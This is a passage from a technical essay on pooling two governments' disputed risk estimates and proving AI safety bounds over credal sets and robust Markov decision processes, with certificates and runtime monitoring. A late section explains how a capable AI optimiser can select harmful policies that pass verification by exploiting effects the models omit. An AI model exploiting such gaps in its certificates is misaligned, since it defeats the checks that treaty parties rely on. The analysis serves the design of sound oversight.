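The mathematical arguments don't settle which pool to use, so the governments might look at which has predicted events best. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method based on log-odds on the probabilities that more than 1,300 experts gave for 69 geopolitical events. The method did better than several common alternatives. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, it takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds and raises it to a power fitted to past data, with the best value estimated at between 1.161 and 3.921. A power above 1 moves the pooled probability further from one half, which is called *extremizing*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a related tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015.

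Extremizing has some theoretical support. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it lacks the properties of a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. But extremizing pushes probabilities away from one half, which it treats as the neutral point. For A and B, a power of 1.161 would lower the pooled p from 0.214 to 0.18, and a power of 3.921 would lower it to 0.006. Any power above about 1.7 gives a figure below A's own 0.10. B could reasonably object that even odds are the wrong neutral point for a hidden hazard, and that adding B's higher estimate shouldn't make the pooled probability lower than A's.

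Newer comparisons use AI forecasters and give a less clear result. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took predictions by 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events, and arranged the forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. In each group, they tested whether pairs of weaker forecasters could match the most accurate one. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). They fitted the pools' weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

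| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best forecaster (of 1,121) | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Linear pooling did better on both measures, though with equal weights the difference was small. The fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, so the best rule in the table is more flexible than the linear pool defined above and could also correct forecasts that ran too high or too low.

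*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports the opposite preference. Its AI system forecast each question five times and combined the results. The paper proves that the plain average of the forecasts has a Brier score no worse than the average of their individual scores. The developers nevertheless averaged log-odds on one benchmark because this worked better there, and they called that preference "empirical, not formal".

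### Why the track record doesn't settle one dispute

These results come from hundreds or thousands of resolved questions, while A and B have only one. Telling from outcomes whether 0.25 or 0.214 was the better pooled estimate would take about 500 disputes with the same pair of estimates, and someone would have to find out in each whether the hazard was real. A year of running W without an accident would be very little evidence about H, because an accident-free year is likely whether or not H is real.

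The questions in forecasting studies also differ from this one. According to AI Impacts, the tournament's organisers chose questions that would resolve within a year and had reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. The estimates for H just fall in that range, but estimates for many catastrophic risks would not, and the pools differ most when one party considers an event extremely unlikely. If one government gave a hazard a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other gave it 1 in 10, the linear pool would be 5% and the geometric pool 0.33%. Evidence on slow, rare events also takes a long time to collect. *Long range subjective probability* scores experts' forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and some of the questions could not be fully scored until 2022.

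The same shortage of data affects the weights. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) classifies weighted averaging as a technique that needs data on past performance. Neither government has a record of predicting hidden hazards in systems that nobody has deployed before, so they would have to negotiate the weights.

A small change in the weights can change whether W complies. W complies under the linear pool if A's weight is at least 56.4%, and under the geometric pool if it is at least 44.6%. The two formulas therefore give different verdicts only when A's weight is between these figures. A negotiator who knew this would argue about the weights and the formula together.

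Dietrich and List say that equal weights are natural if the aim is to represent the parties fairly, but that more competent parties should count for more if the aim is to find the truth. They conclude that linear pooling can be justified by fairness but not by its handling of evidence, even with unequal weights. A linear pool also can't give each party more weight on the subjects it knows best, because using different weights for different events can produce probabilities that don't sum to one. If A knew more about power grids and B more about labour markets, the same pair of weights would have to cover both subjects.

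They also distinguish a compromise, which the parties use only when they act together, from a consensus, which each party adopts as its own belief. Equal weights would probably produce only a compromise. Suppose the governments choose the geometric pool and certify W at 0.93%. B still believes that p is 0.40, so by its own estimate it has agreed to an accident probability of 1.66% under a treaty that allows 1%. B might accept this in exchange for something else, or it might insist that the model keep both governments' estimates as a set of probabilities.

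## Keeping the disagreement: credal sets and how to combine them

If B insists on keeping both governments' estimates, the joint model needs a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Closed means the set includes its edges, so it always has a worst member. The *upper probability* of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *lower probability* is the lowest.

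For a yes-or-no question, a credal set is a range of probabilities, so each government already has one. A's runs from 0.05 to 0.15 and B's from 0.30 to 0.50. Under the wide deployment W, the upper probability of a serious accident is 0.685% for A and 2.05% for B.

With more than two worlds, a list of probability ranges, one for each world, may describe a larger set than the parties intend. Suppose p could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50. Under W, the probability that H is real and an accident happens then lies between 0.2% and 2%, and the probability that H is real and no accident happens lies between 4.8% and 48%. If the modellers store only these ranges, they admit a distribution with 2% for the accident and 4.8% for no accident. In that distribution an accident follows 29% of the time when H is real, although everyone accepts the engineers' figure of 4%. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling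 in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) calls the larger set the *shadow* of the credal set. For a yes-or-no question, the credal set and its shadow are always the same.

### Sets that compose

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, noted in 2022 that researchers had rediscovered credal sets many times under different names, including "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". Kosoy and Appel call them *crisp infradistributions* in infra-Bayesianism. Dalrymple wanted credal sets for the Open Agency Architecture because a world model has to chain together many steps. Some involve chance with known odds, and others involve facts or human choices for which nobody can justify odds. He wrote that convex sets of distributions had turned out to be the standard mathematical structure for chaining both kinds.

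In the first step of a two-step chain, H is real with a probability between 0.05 and 0.50. In the second, W leads to an accident with a probability that depends on H. If the engineers could only place the 4% figure between 3% and 5%, the overall accident probability would range from 0.245% (combining 0.05 with 3%) to 2.55% (combining 0.50 with 5%). The result is another credal set, so the modellers can pass it to the next step.

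Without convexity, an irrelevant chance event can add a new probability to the set. Suppose p, the probability of H, can only be 0.05 or 0.50, and the model also contains a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with H. If one value applies after heads and the other after tails, the probability of H before the toss is 0.275, which is not in the set. A convex set that contains 0.05 and 0.50 already contains 0.275, so the toss doesn't add a new member.

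A commenter who summarised this plan under the 2022 post hoped that credal sets would sit between ordinary probability and pure worst-case reasoning. A policy would not have to survive every freak accident that physics allows, as it would if the planner ignored probabilities, but a system with hidden bad intentions would still fail in at least one model in the set. The commenter thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay in this balance and that a toy example should be able to show it working.

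### Choosing a policy when the probability is a range

Genest and Zidek wrote in their 1986 review that it was unclear how anyone could use a set of probabilities "at the end of the day". Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, some of them before that review. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one in 1989. Their *maxmin* rule gives each option f the value

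J(f) = the minimum, over all distributions P in the set, of the expected utility of f under P,

and chooses the option with the highest value. The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed a more permissive test in 1980. He calls an option *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.

Maxmin and E-admissibility can give different results for W and the limited deployment L. Suppose, for this comparison only, that both governments value the extra benefit of W at one hundredth of the harm from an accident. W raises the accident probability by 0.035p compared with L, so it is the better choice if p is below about 0.29. Under both rules, A should then choose W and B should choose L. For a joint set from 0.05 to 0.50, maxmin selects L because W has the worse worst case. E-admissibility permits both options, because W is better if p is 0.05 and L is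 better if p is 0.50. Two governments could use E-admissibility to draw up a shortlist, but they would need another method to make the final choice.

The treaty's limit works like the maxmin rule, because a certificate that covers a whole credal set has to show that the upper probability of an accident is at most 1%.

### One party's ignorance and two parties' quarrel

Suppose A is certain that p is 0.10 and B is certain that it is 0.40. The smallest credal set that contains both opinions runs from 0.10 to 0.40. A single government that had no idea where in that range p lies would have the same set, but the two situations give governments different reasons to accept a result.

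A government that doesn't know p plans for 0.40 out of its own caution, and it would regard 0.25 as a reasonable possibility. In the quarrel, neither government believes p is 0.25. A thinks planning for 0.40 is a mistake and would do it only as a concession to B, so it might expect something in return. An ignorant government can also commission research, whereas two confident governments may not agree on which research would count.

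Levi also separated two kinds of vagueness within a single party. The party may have an exact probability that nobody has measured precisely, or its opinion may itself have no exact value. Disagreement between parties is different from both, so using a set to represent it needs a separate justification. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, takes its justification from Levi's account of consensus. On that account, parties starting a joint inquiry should keep the judgements they share and suspend judgement on the rest, so that nobody assumes what another party disputes. A and B agree that p is between 0.05 and 0.50. Each can keep its own opinion, but for joint purposes they rule out only the values outside that range, which both reject.

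Levi contrasted this with agreement on a single number. In his view, parties who disagree about a probability can reach one number at the outset only through a process such as voting, bargaining or conversion, not by finding common ground. His argument supports B's demand to keep both estimates, at least until the governments have new evidence.

### Merging the sets

The *hull merge* includes every distribution that any party allows, plus all weighted averages of those distributions. For A and B it gives the range 0.05 to 0.50, with an upper accident probability of 2.05% for W and 0.30% for L.

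An accident probability is an average over worlds, so its highest value on the hull always occurs at a distribution that one of the parties already allows. A policy therefore meets the 1% limit on the hull exactly when it meets the limit on every party's own set. This is the main attraction for a treaty, because the premise of a certificate for L includes every distribution that A or B allows. The drawback for A is that, on a hazard B takes more seriously, A can deploy only what B would have approved alone.

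The *intersection* keeps only the distributions that all parties allow. A's range ends at 0.15 and B's begins at 0.30, so their intersection is empty. If p has one correct value, at least one of the governments is wrong. Intersection suits proven bounds, such as two engineering analyses that each guarantee a range, but it is a poor way to combine opinions. If A widened its range to run from 0.05 to 0.35, the intersection would run from 0.30 to 0.35, narrower than either government's range, although nobody had learned anything. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives an extreme case, in which one expert thinks an event is at least as likely as not and another thinks it is at most as likely as not. The only probability they share is exactly one half, so a decision maker who used the intersection would be certain of that number even though both experts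 were uncertain.

*Point-by-point averaging* takes one distribution from each party's set, pools them, and repeats this for every combination. With equal weights, linear averaging gives A and B the range 0.175 to 0.325. Marchetti and Antonucci obtain a geometric version by treating the parties' opinions as uncertain evidence about the same variable. It gives A and B the range 0.131 to 0.296.

Linear averaging and the hull merge are two ends of one family. Crès and colleagues define it with a set Λ of permitted weightings:

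C₀ = all distributions λ₁P₁ + … + λₙPₙ, with the weights λ taken from Λ and each Pᵢ from party i's set.

This is linear averaging if Λ contains a single weighting, and the hull merge if Λ contains every possible weighting. The governments could also agree on a set in between, such as all weightings that give A between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Merging rule | Range for p | Upper accident probability, W | Upper accident probability, L |
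|---|---|---|---|
| Hull merge | 0.05 to 0.50 | 2.05% | 0.30% |
| Linear, A's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.36 | 1.50% | 0.24% |
| Linear, equal weights | 0.175 to 0.325 | 1.37% | 0.23% |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.131 to 0.296 | 1.25% | 0.22% |
| Intersection | Empty | None | None |

Every rule that gives an answer excludes W and allows L. The geometric pool of the two midpoints had allowed W, at 0.93%, but the set version excludes it because it must also cover the case where both governments' highest estimates are right. Linear averaging would allow W only if A had at least 77% of the weight, compared with 56% when the governments pooled their midpoints. Keeping the ranges therefore strengthens the cautious side even when the governments average them.

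Crès and colleagues also prove a result that could help governments protect secrets. Under the maxmin rule, merging the sets with the weights in Λ and then finding an option's worst case gives the same answer as finding each party's worst case separately and applying the least favourable weighting in Λ to those. With equal weights, A could report 0.685% for W and B 2.05%, and the average is 1.37%, the same as the merged set gives. Neither would have to disclose its range for p, but they would have to report a figure for every policy under consideration. In this simple example, anyone who knew the engineers' formula could work backwards from a party's figure to one end of its range.

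### Which properties survive

Earlier researchers, including Peter Walley in 1982, had already used the impossibility theorems about pools to argue for sets. In 1998, Moral and del Sagrado studied how to merge opinions that are themselves sets, but according to Stewart and Ojea Quintana they did not adapt the pooling properties to sets. Stewart and Ojea Quintana did this for the hull merge, in the case where each party starts with a single distribution. They proved that the hull merge satisfies unanimity, marginalisation and external Bayesianity without a dictator, which Genest's theorem rules out for pools that produce a single distribution.

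| | Hull merge | Intersection | Linear averaging | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Event-wise independence, marginalisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | Yes | Yes, if the evidence rules out no world | No | Yes |

External Bayesianity, which means that updating before or after merging gives the same result, is the hardest of these properties to combine with the others. The linear pool lacks it because updating shifts the weights towards the party that gave the evidence higher probability. The hull contains every weighted average, so it still contains the one with the shifted weights.

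The same argument applies when the parties start with ranges. The test result is again four times as likely if H is real. Merging A's and B's ranges gives 0.174 to 0.80 whether the governments merge or update first. Linear averaging gives 0.459 to 0.658 if they merge first and 0.403 to 0.607 if they update first, so an official could still gain by timing the release of the result.

Geometric averaging can break unanimity when opinions are sets. Suppose A and B have the same credal set, which contains two distributions over three worlds, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and all their weighted averages. Both governments are sure that the third world has probability 0.1. But the equal-weight geometric average of the two distributions gives the third world 0.15, a probability that neither government considers possible.

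Intersection fails marginalisation for a simpler reason. Two governments might agree exactly on the probability of H, but their full models would have no distribution in common if they disagreed about something unrelated.

In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the result to other kinds of updating, including a form of Jeffrey conditioning, which handles evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain. Unlike multiplicative pooling, the hull merge gives a different result when one party updates on private evidence before merging than when the whole group updates on it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this a strength, because evidence that only one party has is not common ground. But it also means the hull merge cannot combine separate pieces of evidence. If the members of the climate panel all say 0.9 on separate evidence,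 the hull contains only 0.9.

Whether a merging rule respects shared preferences is a separate question. Suppose every party values an option at least as highly as some average of its valuations of other options. Crès and colleagues prove that the joint decision maker will always do the same if and only if it uses a set of weights Λ in the way described above. Hill (2018), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives the same family of rules from the ordinary Pareto condition, that the group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. This derivation also assumes that the group's valuation of an option depends only on the members' valuations of that option. Crès and colleagues assume that all parties have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs. That fits A and B if they argue only about H, but not if they also disagree about what counts as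 harm.

### One outlier

The most common complaint about the hull merge is that one extreme opinion can make it useless. If nine governments put p at 0.10 and a tenth puts it at 0.90, the hull runs from 0.10 to 0.90, and the upper accident probability for W is 3.61%. Robert Nau objected in *The aggregation of imprecise probabilities* (2002) that a union of opinions can only grow as more people join, whereas one would expect a larger group to become more precise. He also objected that the union gives no extra weight to people who know more.

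Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that this is what a search for common ground should do, because the more opinions a group includes, the less its members share. They say the group narrows the set by collecting evidence. If a test gave a result four times as likely when H is not real, the hull for A and B would shrink to the range 0.013 to 0.20, and W would comply at 0.88%. They add that people often don't seek consensus with someone they consider ill-informed, and that a modest member can widen or change its own opinion before the merge. Neither point helps much with a treaty, because governments can't choose their neighbours and few would admit that they know less than the rest.

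Limiting the weights is a more practical remedy. If each government's weight is capped at 0.15, the highest value of p in the ten-government example is 0.22, and W complies at 0.96%. With a cap of 0.20, the highest value is 0.26 and W fails at 1.11%. Nau's own method has a similar effect. Experts bet against a common opponent, with limits on their stakes, so the group's upper and lower probabilities reflect how confident each expert is. Any such remedy loses the hull's guarantee, so the certificate no longer covers the tenth government's belief that W has a 3.61% chance of causing an accident.

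Destercke and Antoine's *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets* describes a compromise between intersection, which is often empty, and union, which is often uninformative. The method finds the largest groups of parties whose sets overlap, intersects the sets within each group, and then combines the results. Finding these groups is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives an efficient way to do so for one common type of set. The method would change nothing with only A and B, because their ranges don't overlap and each government would be its own group.

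The damage an outlier does also depends on the policies available. The ten governments could still certify L, which meets the limit whatever p is.

### Probabilities that nobody holds

The hull for A and B contains 0.20, which lies outside both governments' ranges. Levi defends including such values by arguing that every average of two opinions is a possible resolution of the disagreement, and that parties who are suspending judgement should not rule any of them out in advance.

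Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, show how averaging distributions can go wrong. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. The probability of two heads is 0.01 if the coin's bias is 0.1, and 0.25 if it is 0.5. Averaging the two distributions gives 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads then tails, and the tosses are no longer independent. If the person treats these averages as fair odds, an opponent can sell them a ticket that pays $100 on two heads for $13, and buy from them a ticket that pays $150 on heads then tails for $25.50. The opponent's expected profit is then positive for every bias strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, and can be as high as $10 a round.

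They also describe a choice among three actions in which one action is not the best under either of two opinions but is the best under their average. Because the hull includes that average, the action is admissible under Levi's test. Kyburg and Pittarelli call this unnecessary indecisiveness, although two governments might welcome a second choice that both could accept.

One reply is to leave out the averages and keep only the opinions that the parties hold. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that this simpler set has all the properties they proved for the hull and also preserves independence. With the full hull, independence survives only in a weaker form. If every party considers two events independent, learning that one occurred does not change the range of probabilities for the other. But dropping convexity would bring back the problem with irrelevant coin tosses and give up the structure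 that Dalrymple wanted for chaining the steps of a world model.

The dispute matters little for a safety bound. Including the averages never raises a fixed policy's upper accident probability, so a certificate that covers both governments' ranges also covers the averages. The dispute would matter if the governments used Levi's test to choose among policies, or if someone picked one average from the hull and treated it as the agreed probability.

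### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can make a credal set less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose an official who knows whether H is real tosses a fair coin in private and announces only whether the two match, meaning heads with a real hazard or tails with none. Before the announcement, everyone gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. After a match, the probability of heads becomes p, which lies between 0.05 and 0.50 on the hull. After a mismatch, it becomes 1 − p, which lies between 0.50 and 0.95.

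This looks paradoxical if the set represents one party's ignorance, but less so if it represents a disagreement between two parties. A and B agreed about the coin until the announcement tied it to the question they disagree on. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that dilation can happen in the short run and say that enough evidence generally makes a set narrower, but a treaty can't always wait for enough evidence. If it requires the parties to recompute the merged set whenever they learn something, a policy that complied one day could lose its certificate the next because of a report that favoured neither side.

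### How many parties held each opinion

Crès and colleagues point out that the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, or nine give it 0.1 and one gives it 0.4. A narrower set of weights would distinguish the two cases, because the large group could never lose most of its weight.

Governments may not want a view to carry more weight because more of them hold it. If nine allies rely on one intelligence report, their nine opinions provide no more evidence than one. Counting each opinion would also reward whichever side brings more allies into the treaty. Under equal-weight averaging, a third government that shared B's range would raise the upper accident probability for W from 1.37% to 1.60%. The hull would not change, so neither A nor B could alter the safety bound by recruiting governments that share its own range.

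## Proving a safety bound over a whole set of models

For the choice between W and L, proving a bound over the merged set takes one line of arithmetic, because the worst value of p lies at one end of the range. But an AI system that runs a power grid would act thousands of times, and each action could lead to several states with disputed probabilities. A verifier then has to find the worst case over a long chain of steps, and how the modellers merge A's and B's beliefs along that chain can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

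### The worst case, one step at a time

The usual formal model of such a system is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It lists the states the world can be in and the actions available in each, and it gives every action a probability distribution over the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys a version that replaces each distribution with a set of them. It describes this version as a game between the system and an imaginary opponent called *nature*. The system chooses an action, and nature picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the system. A bound that holds against this opponent holds for every distribution in the set.

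Let V(s) be the probability of harm from state s when the system plays its best and nature plays its worst. V is 1 in every harmful state. In the other states,

V(s) = min over actions a of ( max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions allowed after action a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. To check one fixed policy, the verifier leaves out the minimum and uses the action the policy prescribes. It starts with V at 0 outside the harmful states, applies the formula to every state, and repeats. After n rounds, V covers harm within the next n steps.

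The maximum over P is easy to find if the set gives each next state a lower and an upper probability. This kind of model is an *interval MDP*. Suppose a grid controller's action can lead to a blackout (probability 0.1% to 1%), a fault (5% to 20%) or normal running (70% to 95%). A blackout counts as harm, a fault leads to harm later with probability 10%, and normal running does so with probability 0.2%. The worst-case calculation has three steps:

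1. Give every next state its lower probability. These add up to 75.1%, which leaves 24.9% to distribute.
2. Raise the most dangerous states to their upper limits first. The blackout takes 0.9 points and the fault takes 15.
3. Give the remaining 9 points to normal running, which ends at 79%.

The worst-case probability of harm is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.79 × 0.002, or about 3.2%. Because the states are sorted this way, the verifier doesn't have to check every corner of the set, the extreme distributions where the maximum could lie. For one family of intervals, a formula in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives almost 3.9 million corners for a step with only 21 possible next states.

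Stopping the repetition too early is dangerous because the numbers approach the true risk from below, so the result is too low. *Interval iteration* avoids this by running a second calculation downwards from 1 and stopping when the two nearly meet. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives proofs, checked by a proof assistant, that this method is correct for MDPs with exact probabilities.

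### Certificates that are costly to find and cheap to check

A second government does not have to repeat the calculation if the first one provides a certificate. For a fixed policy, the certificate gives each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1. This number is 1 in harmful states. In every other state, it must be at least the average of x over the next states under every allowed distribution.

Suppose x = 0.008 in the starting state. At each step, the expected value of x can only stay the same or fall. Every harmful run reaches a state where x is 1, so if more than 0.8% of runs were harmful, the expected value would exceed 0.008. The probability of harm is therefore at most 0.8% for every distribution in the set. The checker makes one worst-case comparison for each state.

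A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected value never rises, and a certificate based on one is a *supermartingale certificate*. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed a version for ordinary MDPs and used a proof assistant to prove that any accepted certificate is correct. They generated a checker from that proof and extended Storm, a widely used verification program, to produce the certificates. Checking the certificates exposed bugs in the team's additions to Storm. Rounding errors also invalidated many certificates, so the checker uses exact fractions.

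Their certificates assume one exact distribution for each action. But when the policy is fixed, a checker can treat nature's choices as the actions of an ordinary MDP, and the same theorem then covers a set of distributions.

A table can't hold one number per state when the states are continuous, like the voltages and frequencies in a power grid. Researchers then look for a formula for x, and recent work trains a neural network to provide it. Ammann expects this to be the practical route for systems with neural controllers, where nobody could write the certificate by hand. Checking the formula is harder than checking a table because the check has to cover every point in the space, but it still takes far less computation than the search.

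### How large a system the tools can handle

Suilen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Storm and PRISM, another established verification program, both support basic interval MDPs, but that general tool support was "still relatively limited". Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) released *IntervalMDP.jl*, a package that runs the calculation in parallel on CPUs or GPUs. On their examples, it ran substantially faster and used substantially less memory than existing tools.

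Bahmani and colleagues tested their methods on a drone that has to reach a target safely and a spacecraft that has to follow a set path. Each run used 8 processors and 64 GB of memory.

| Model | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 787 to 2,430 | 0.52 to 14.9 million |
| Spacecraft | 3,200 to 7,200 | 1 to 6 million |

The experiments used these sizes, which are not hard limits, but models grow quickly as they get more detailed. The drone model's states are regions of continuous space, and tripling the number of regions multiplied the number of transitions by about 29. A model of society would need far more states, since thirteen yes-or-no facts alone give 8,192 combinations, more than the number of states in the largest spacecraft model.

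All of these test models are *stable*, meaning that every event is either impossible or has a lower probability above zero. A merged model can be unstable, because if A rules out an event that B thinks possible, the merged interval starts at zero. The certificate described above still works for a plain bound on harm. But Bahmani and colleagues show that, in the general case, requirements such as "the grid always recovers eventually" need the more demanding methods used for games against an opponent.

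### What merging step by step costs

Suppose harm requires two failures, one after the other. Government A gives the first a probability of 5% and the second 50%, while government B gives them 50% and 5%. Both calculate a 2.5% chance of harm, even though they disagree about the probability of each step.

If the modellers merge the two opinions at each step, each probability can be anything from 0.05 to 0.5. The worst case is 0.5 at both steps, so the bound becomes 25%. That case pairs B's pessimism about the first step with A's pessimism about the second, a combination neither government believes.

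The modellers could instead mix the two models as wholes, with some weight on A's entire model and the rest on B's. The probability of harm in the mixture is the weighted average of the two governments' figures, so for a fixed policy it can never exceed the higher one. Here it is 2.5% for every weighting. The table compares the methods, using equal weights for the averages:

| Model | First step | Second step, if the first happened | Harm |
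|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| B's | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Average of the whole models | 0.275 | 0.091 | 2.5% |
| Average of each step separately | 0.275 | 0.275 | 7.6% |
| Worst case of the step-by-step merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

The average of the whole models gives the second step a probability of only 0.091 because the first step is evidence about which party is right. B considers the first step ten times as likely as A does, so once it has happened, the mixture gives B's model ten times the weight of A's, and B thinks the second step unlikely. A step-by-step merge ignores this evidence.

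The gap widens as the chain gets longer. If harm needs four things to go wrong and the governments' probabilities alternate in the same way, each government computes 0.0625%, below the treaty's 1% limit. The step-by-step merge gives 6.25%, so the joint proof would fail even though A and B would each sign based on their own estimates.

The step-by-step merge assumes that the set of models is *rectangular*, meaning that nature's choice after one state and action does not limit its choice after any other. Suilen and colleagues explain that modellers accept this assumption because it makes the worst case for a given policy easier to compute. If the set is also convex, the computation takes polynomial time. If the choices are linked, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

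Suilen and colleagues report a proof by Garud Iyengar that, in a rectangular set of this kind, the worst case is the same whether nature must repeat its choice when the system returns to a state or can choose again. Requiring nature to repeat its choice would therefore not reduce the extra pessimism, which arises because the set doesn't link nature's choices at different steps.

The worst-case guarantee can also depend on whether nature sees the system's action before choosing the unknown probabilities. In one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, two actions share an unknown probability, and the system can secure an expected reward of 55 if nature sees its action first and 75 if it does not. Two governments that write "worst case" into a treaty would therefore have to specify which rule they mean.

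### Giving each disagreement a name

In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) give a way to record which unknowns are linked. They start from a small programming language with two kinds of random choice, a fair coin and an urn with unknown contents. In one program, the coin picks one of two branches. The first branch uses a draw from the urn to return red or green, and the second uses the same draw to return red or blue, so green and blue are always equally likely. If each branch has its own urn, the program can also return red half the time, blue half the time, and never green.

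The two programs describe different sets of distributions, but Liell-Cock and Staton prove that a language must treat them as the same if it obeys two ordinary rules. The first is that the order of two unrelated steps does not matter, and the second is that a line shared by both branches of an "if" statement can be moved in or out of it. Credal sets alone break the first rule. This qualifies davidad's 2022 view that convex sets are the standard structure for chaining chance and ignorance.

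They solve this by giving every unknown choice a name. Steps that use the same name share one choice, while steps with different names have separate choices. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those from chaining credal sets, and can be tighter. If the modellers in the two-step example used one name for the choice between A's model and B's at both steps, the set would contain all mixtures of the two whole models, and the bound would be 2.5%. If they used a different name for each step, the bound would be 25%.

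Staton presented the idea early in ARIA's programme, at a workshop in March 2024, and ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) identifies imprecise probabilities of reaching a state as the most important feature to model. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) turns the idea into a working language. The names of the unknown choices appear in a program's type, so a reader can see which uncertainties the program depends on. The language translates random and unknown choices into the same data structure and distinguishes between them only when it computes the answer.

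If they used names, A and B would also have to settle whether their disagreements are connected. If they differ about both steps because they differ about one underlying fact, a single name is right. But if the first dispute is about hardware and the second is about how operators react, A could be wrong about one and right about the other. Both governments should then take 25% seriously as a possibility, even though neither expects it.

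### One certificate for each party

The governments could also leave their models unmerged. The verifier would check the same policy against each model and produce a certificate for each. If both certificates give a bound below 1%, the risk under every mixture of the two whole models is also below 1%. Each government can rely on the certificate from its own model. A treaty with ten parties would need ten checks.

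In the running example, L would pass both checks and W would fail B's, the same verdicts as under the hull merge. They match because the governments disagree about only one step, whether H is real, so there are no separate steps for nature to combine. A four-step plan like the one above would pass with separate certificates but fail with a step-by-step merge.

Formal methods researchers already study this arrangement as a *multi-environment MDP*, a finite list of models with the same states and actions but different probabilities. Checking a given policy only requires checking it in each model. Finding a good policy is harder, because the best one may depend on past observations, which help show which model fits. In the two-step example, a policy with memory could act as if B were right after the first failure. The checker would then need to add the policy's memory to the states, which makes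 each model larger.

Suilen and colleagues also report that, for goals the system must reach with probability one, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for two models but is PSPACE-complete when the number of models is unrestricted. That makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, and it is believed to be harder. A coalition of many governments would therefore depend heavily on capable AI systems to find a policy, though each government could still check the result with little computation.

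Separate certificates protect less than a step-by-step merge because they do not cover a world in which A is right about the hardware and B is right about the operators. They also require A and B to describe the world with the same states and actions, even if the two disagree about every probability.

### When reality lies outside every model

A safety bound can be validly proved over all the parties' models and still be false in the real world. If both governments rely on the same mistaken source, keeping their views separate does not correct the error. For example, A and B both accept the engineers' figure of 0.5% for the probability of an accident under L if H is real. If the true figure is 3% and p is 0.50, B's highest value, the accident probability is 1.55%, although both governments hold a valid certificate that it is at most 0.30%.

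Capable AI systems make such gaps more dangerous. The commenter who summarised davidad's 2022 plan warned that anything able to find the policy is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". This can happen without the system intending any harm. Suppose 1% of the policies that pass verification cause harm through an effect that every model omits. A search through 1,000 of them will almost certainly find at least one harmful policy, and if skipping a precaution makes that policy outperform the rest, the search will select it. A stronger optimiser examines more candidates, so it is more likely to select a harmful one.

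One reply is to widen the sets, so that more of the dangerous policies fail in at least one model. The engineers could replace their 0.5% with a range up to 1.9%, and L would still meet the 1% limit over both governments' ranges for p. W already fails over B's range. Widening helps if a number is wrong, but not if the models leave out an event, because there is no probability to widen. The modellers can add a catch-all state for "anything else" and count it as harm, but then they need a probability for that state, and it adds up over thousands of steps.

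The other reply is to watch the system after deployment. Ammann lists run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming observations fit the model, as an additional layer of defence. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests the certificate itself. It watches one run of the real system and raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that the certificate's value is rising on average when it should not.

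In the paper's example, a robot climbs towards a target. According to the model, it moves forward 0.01 at each step with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. If the hill is steeper than the model assumes, the robot slips more often.

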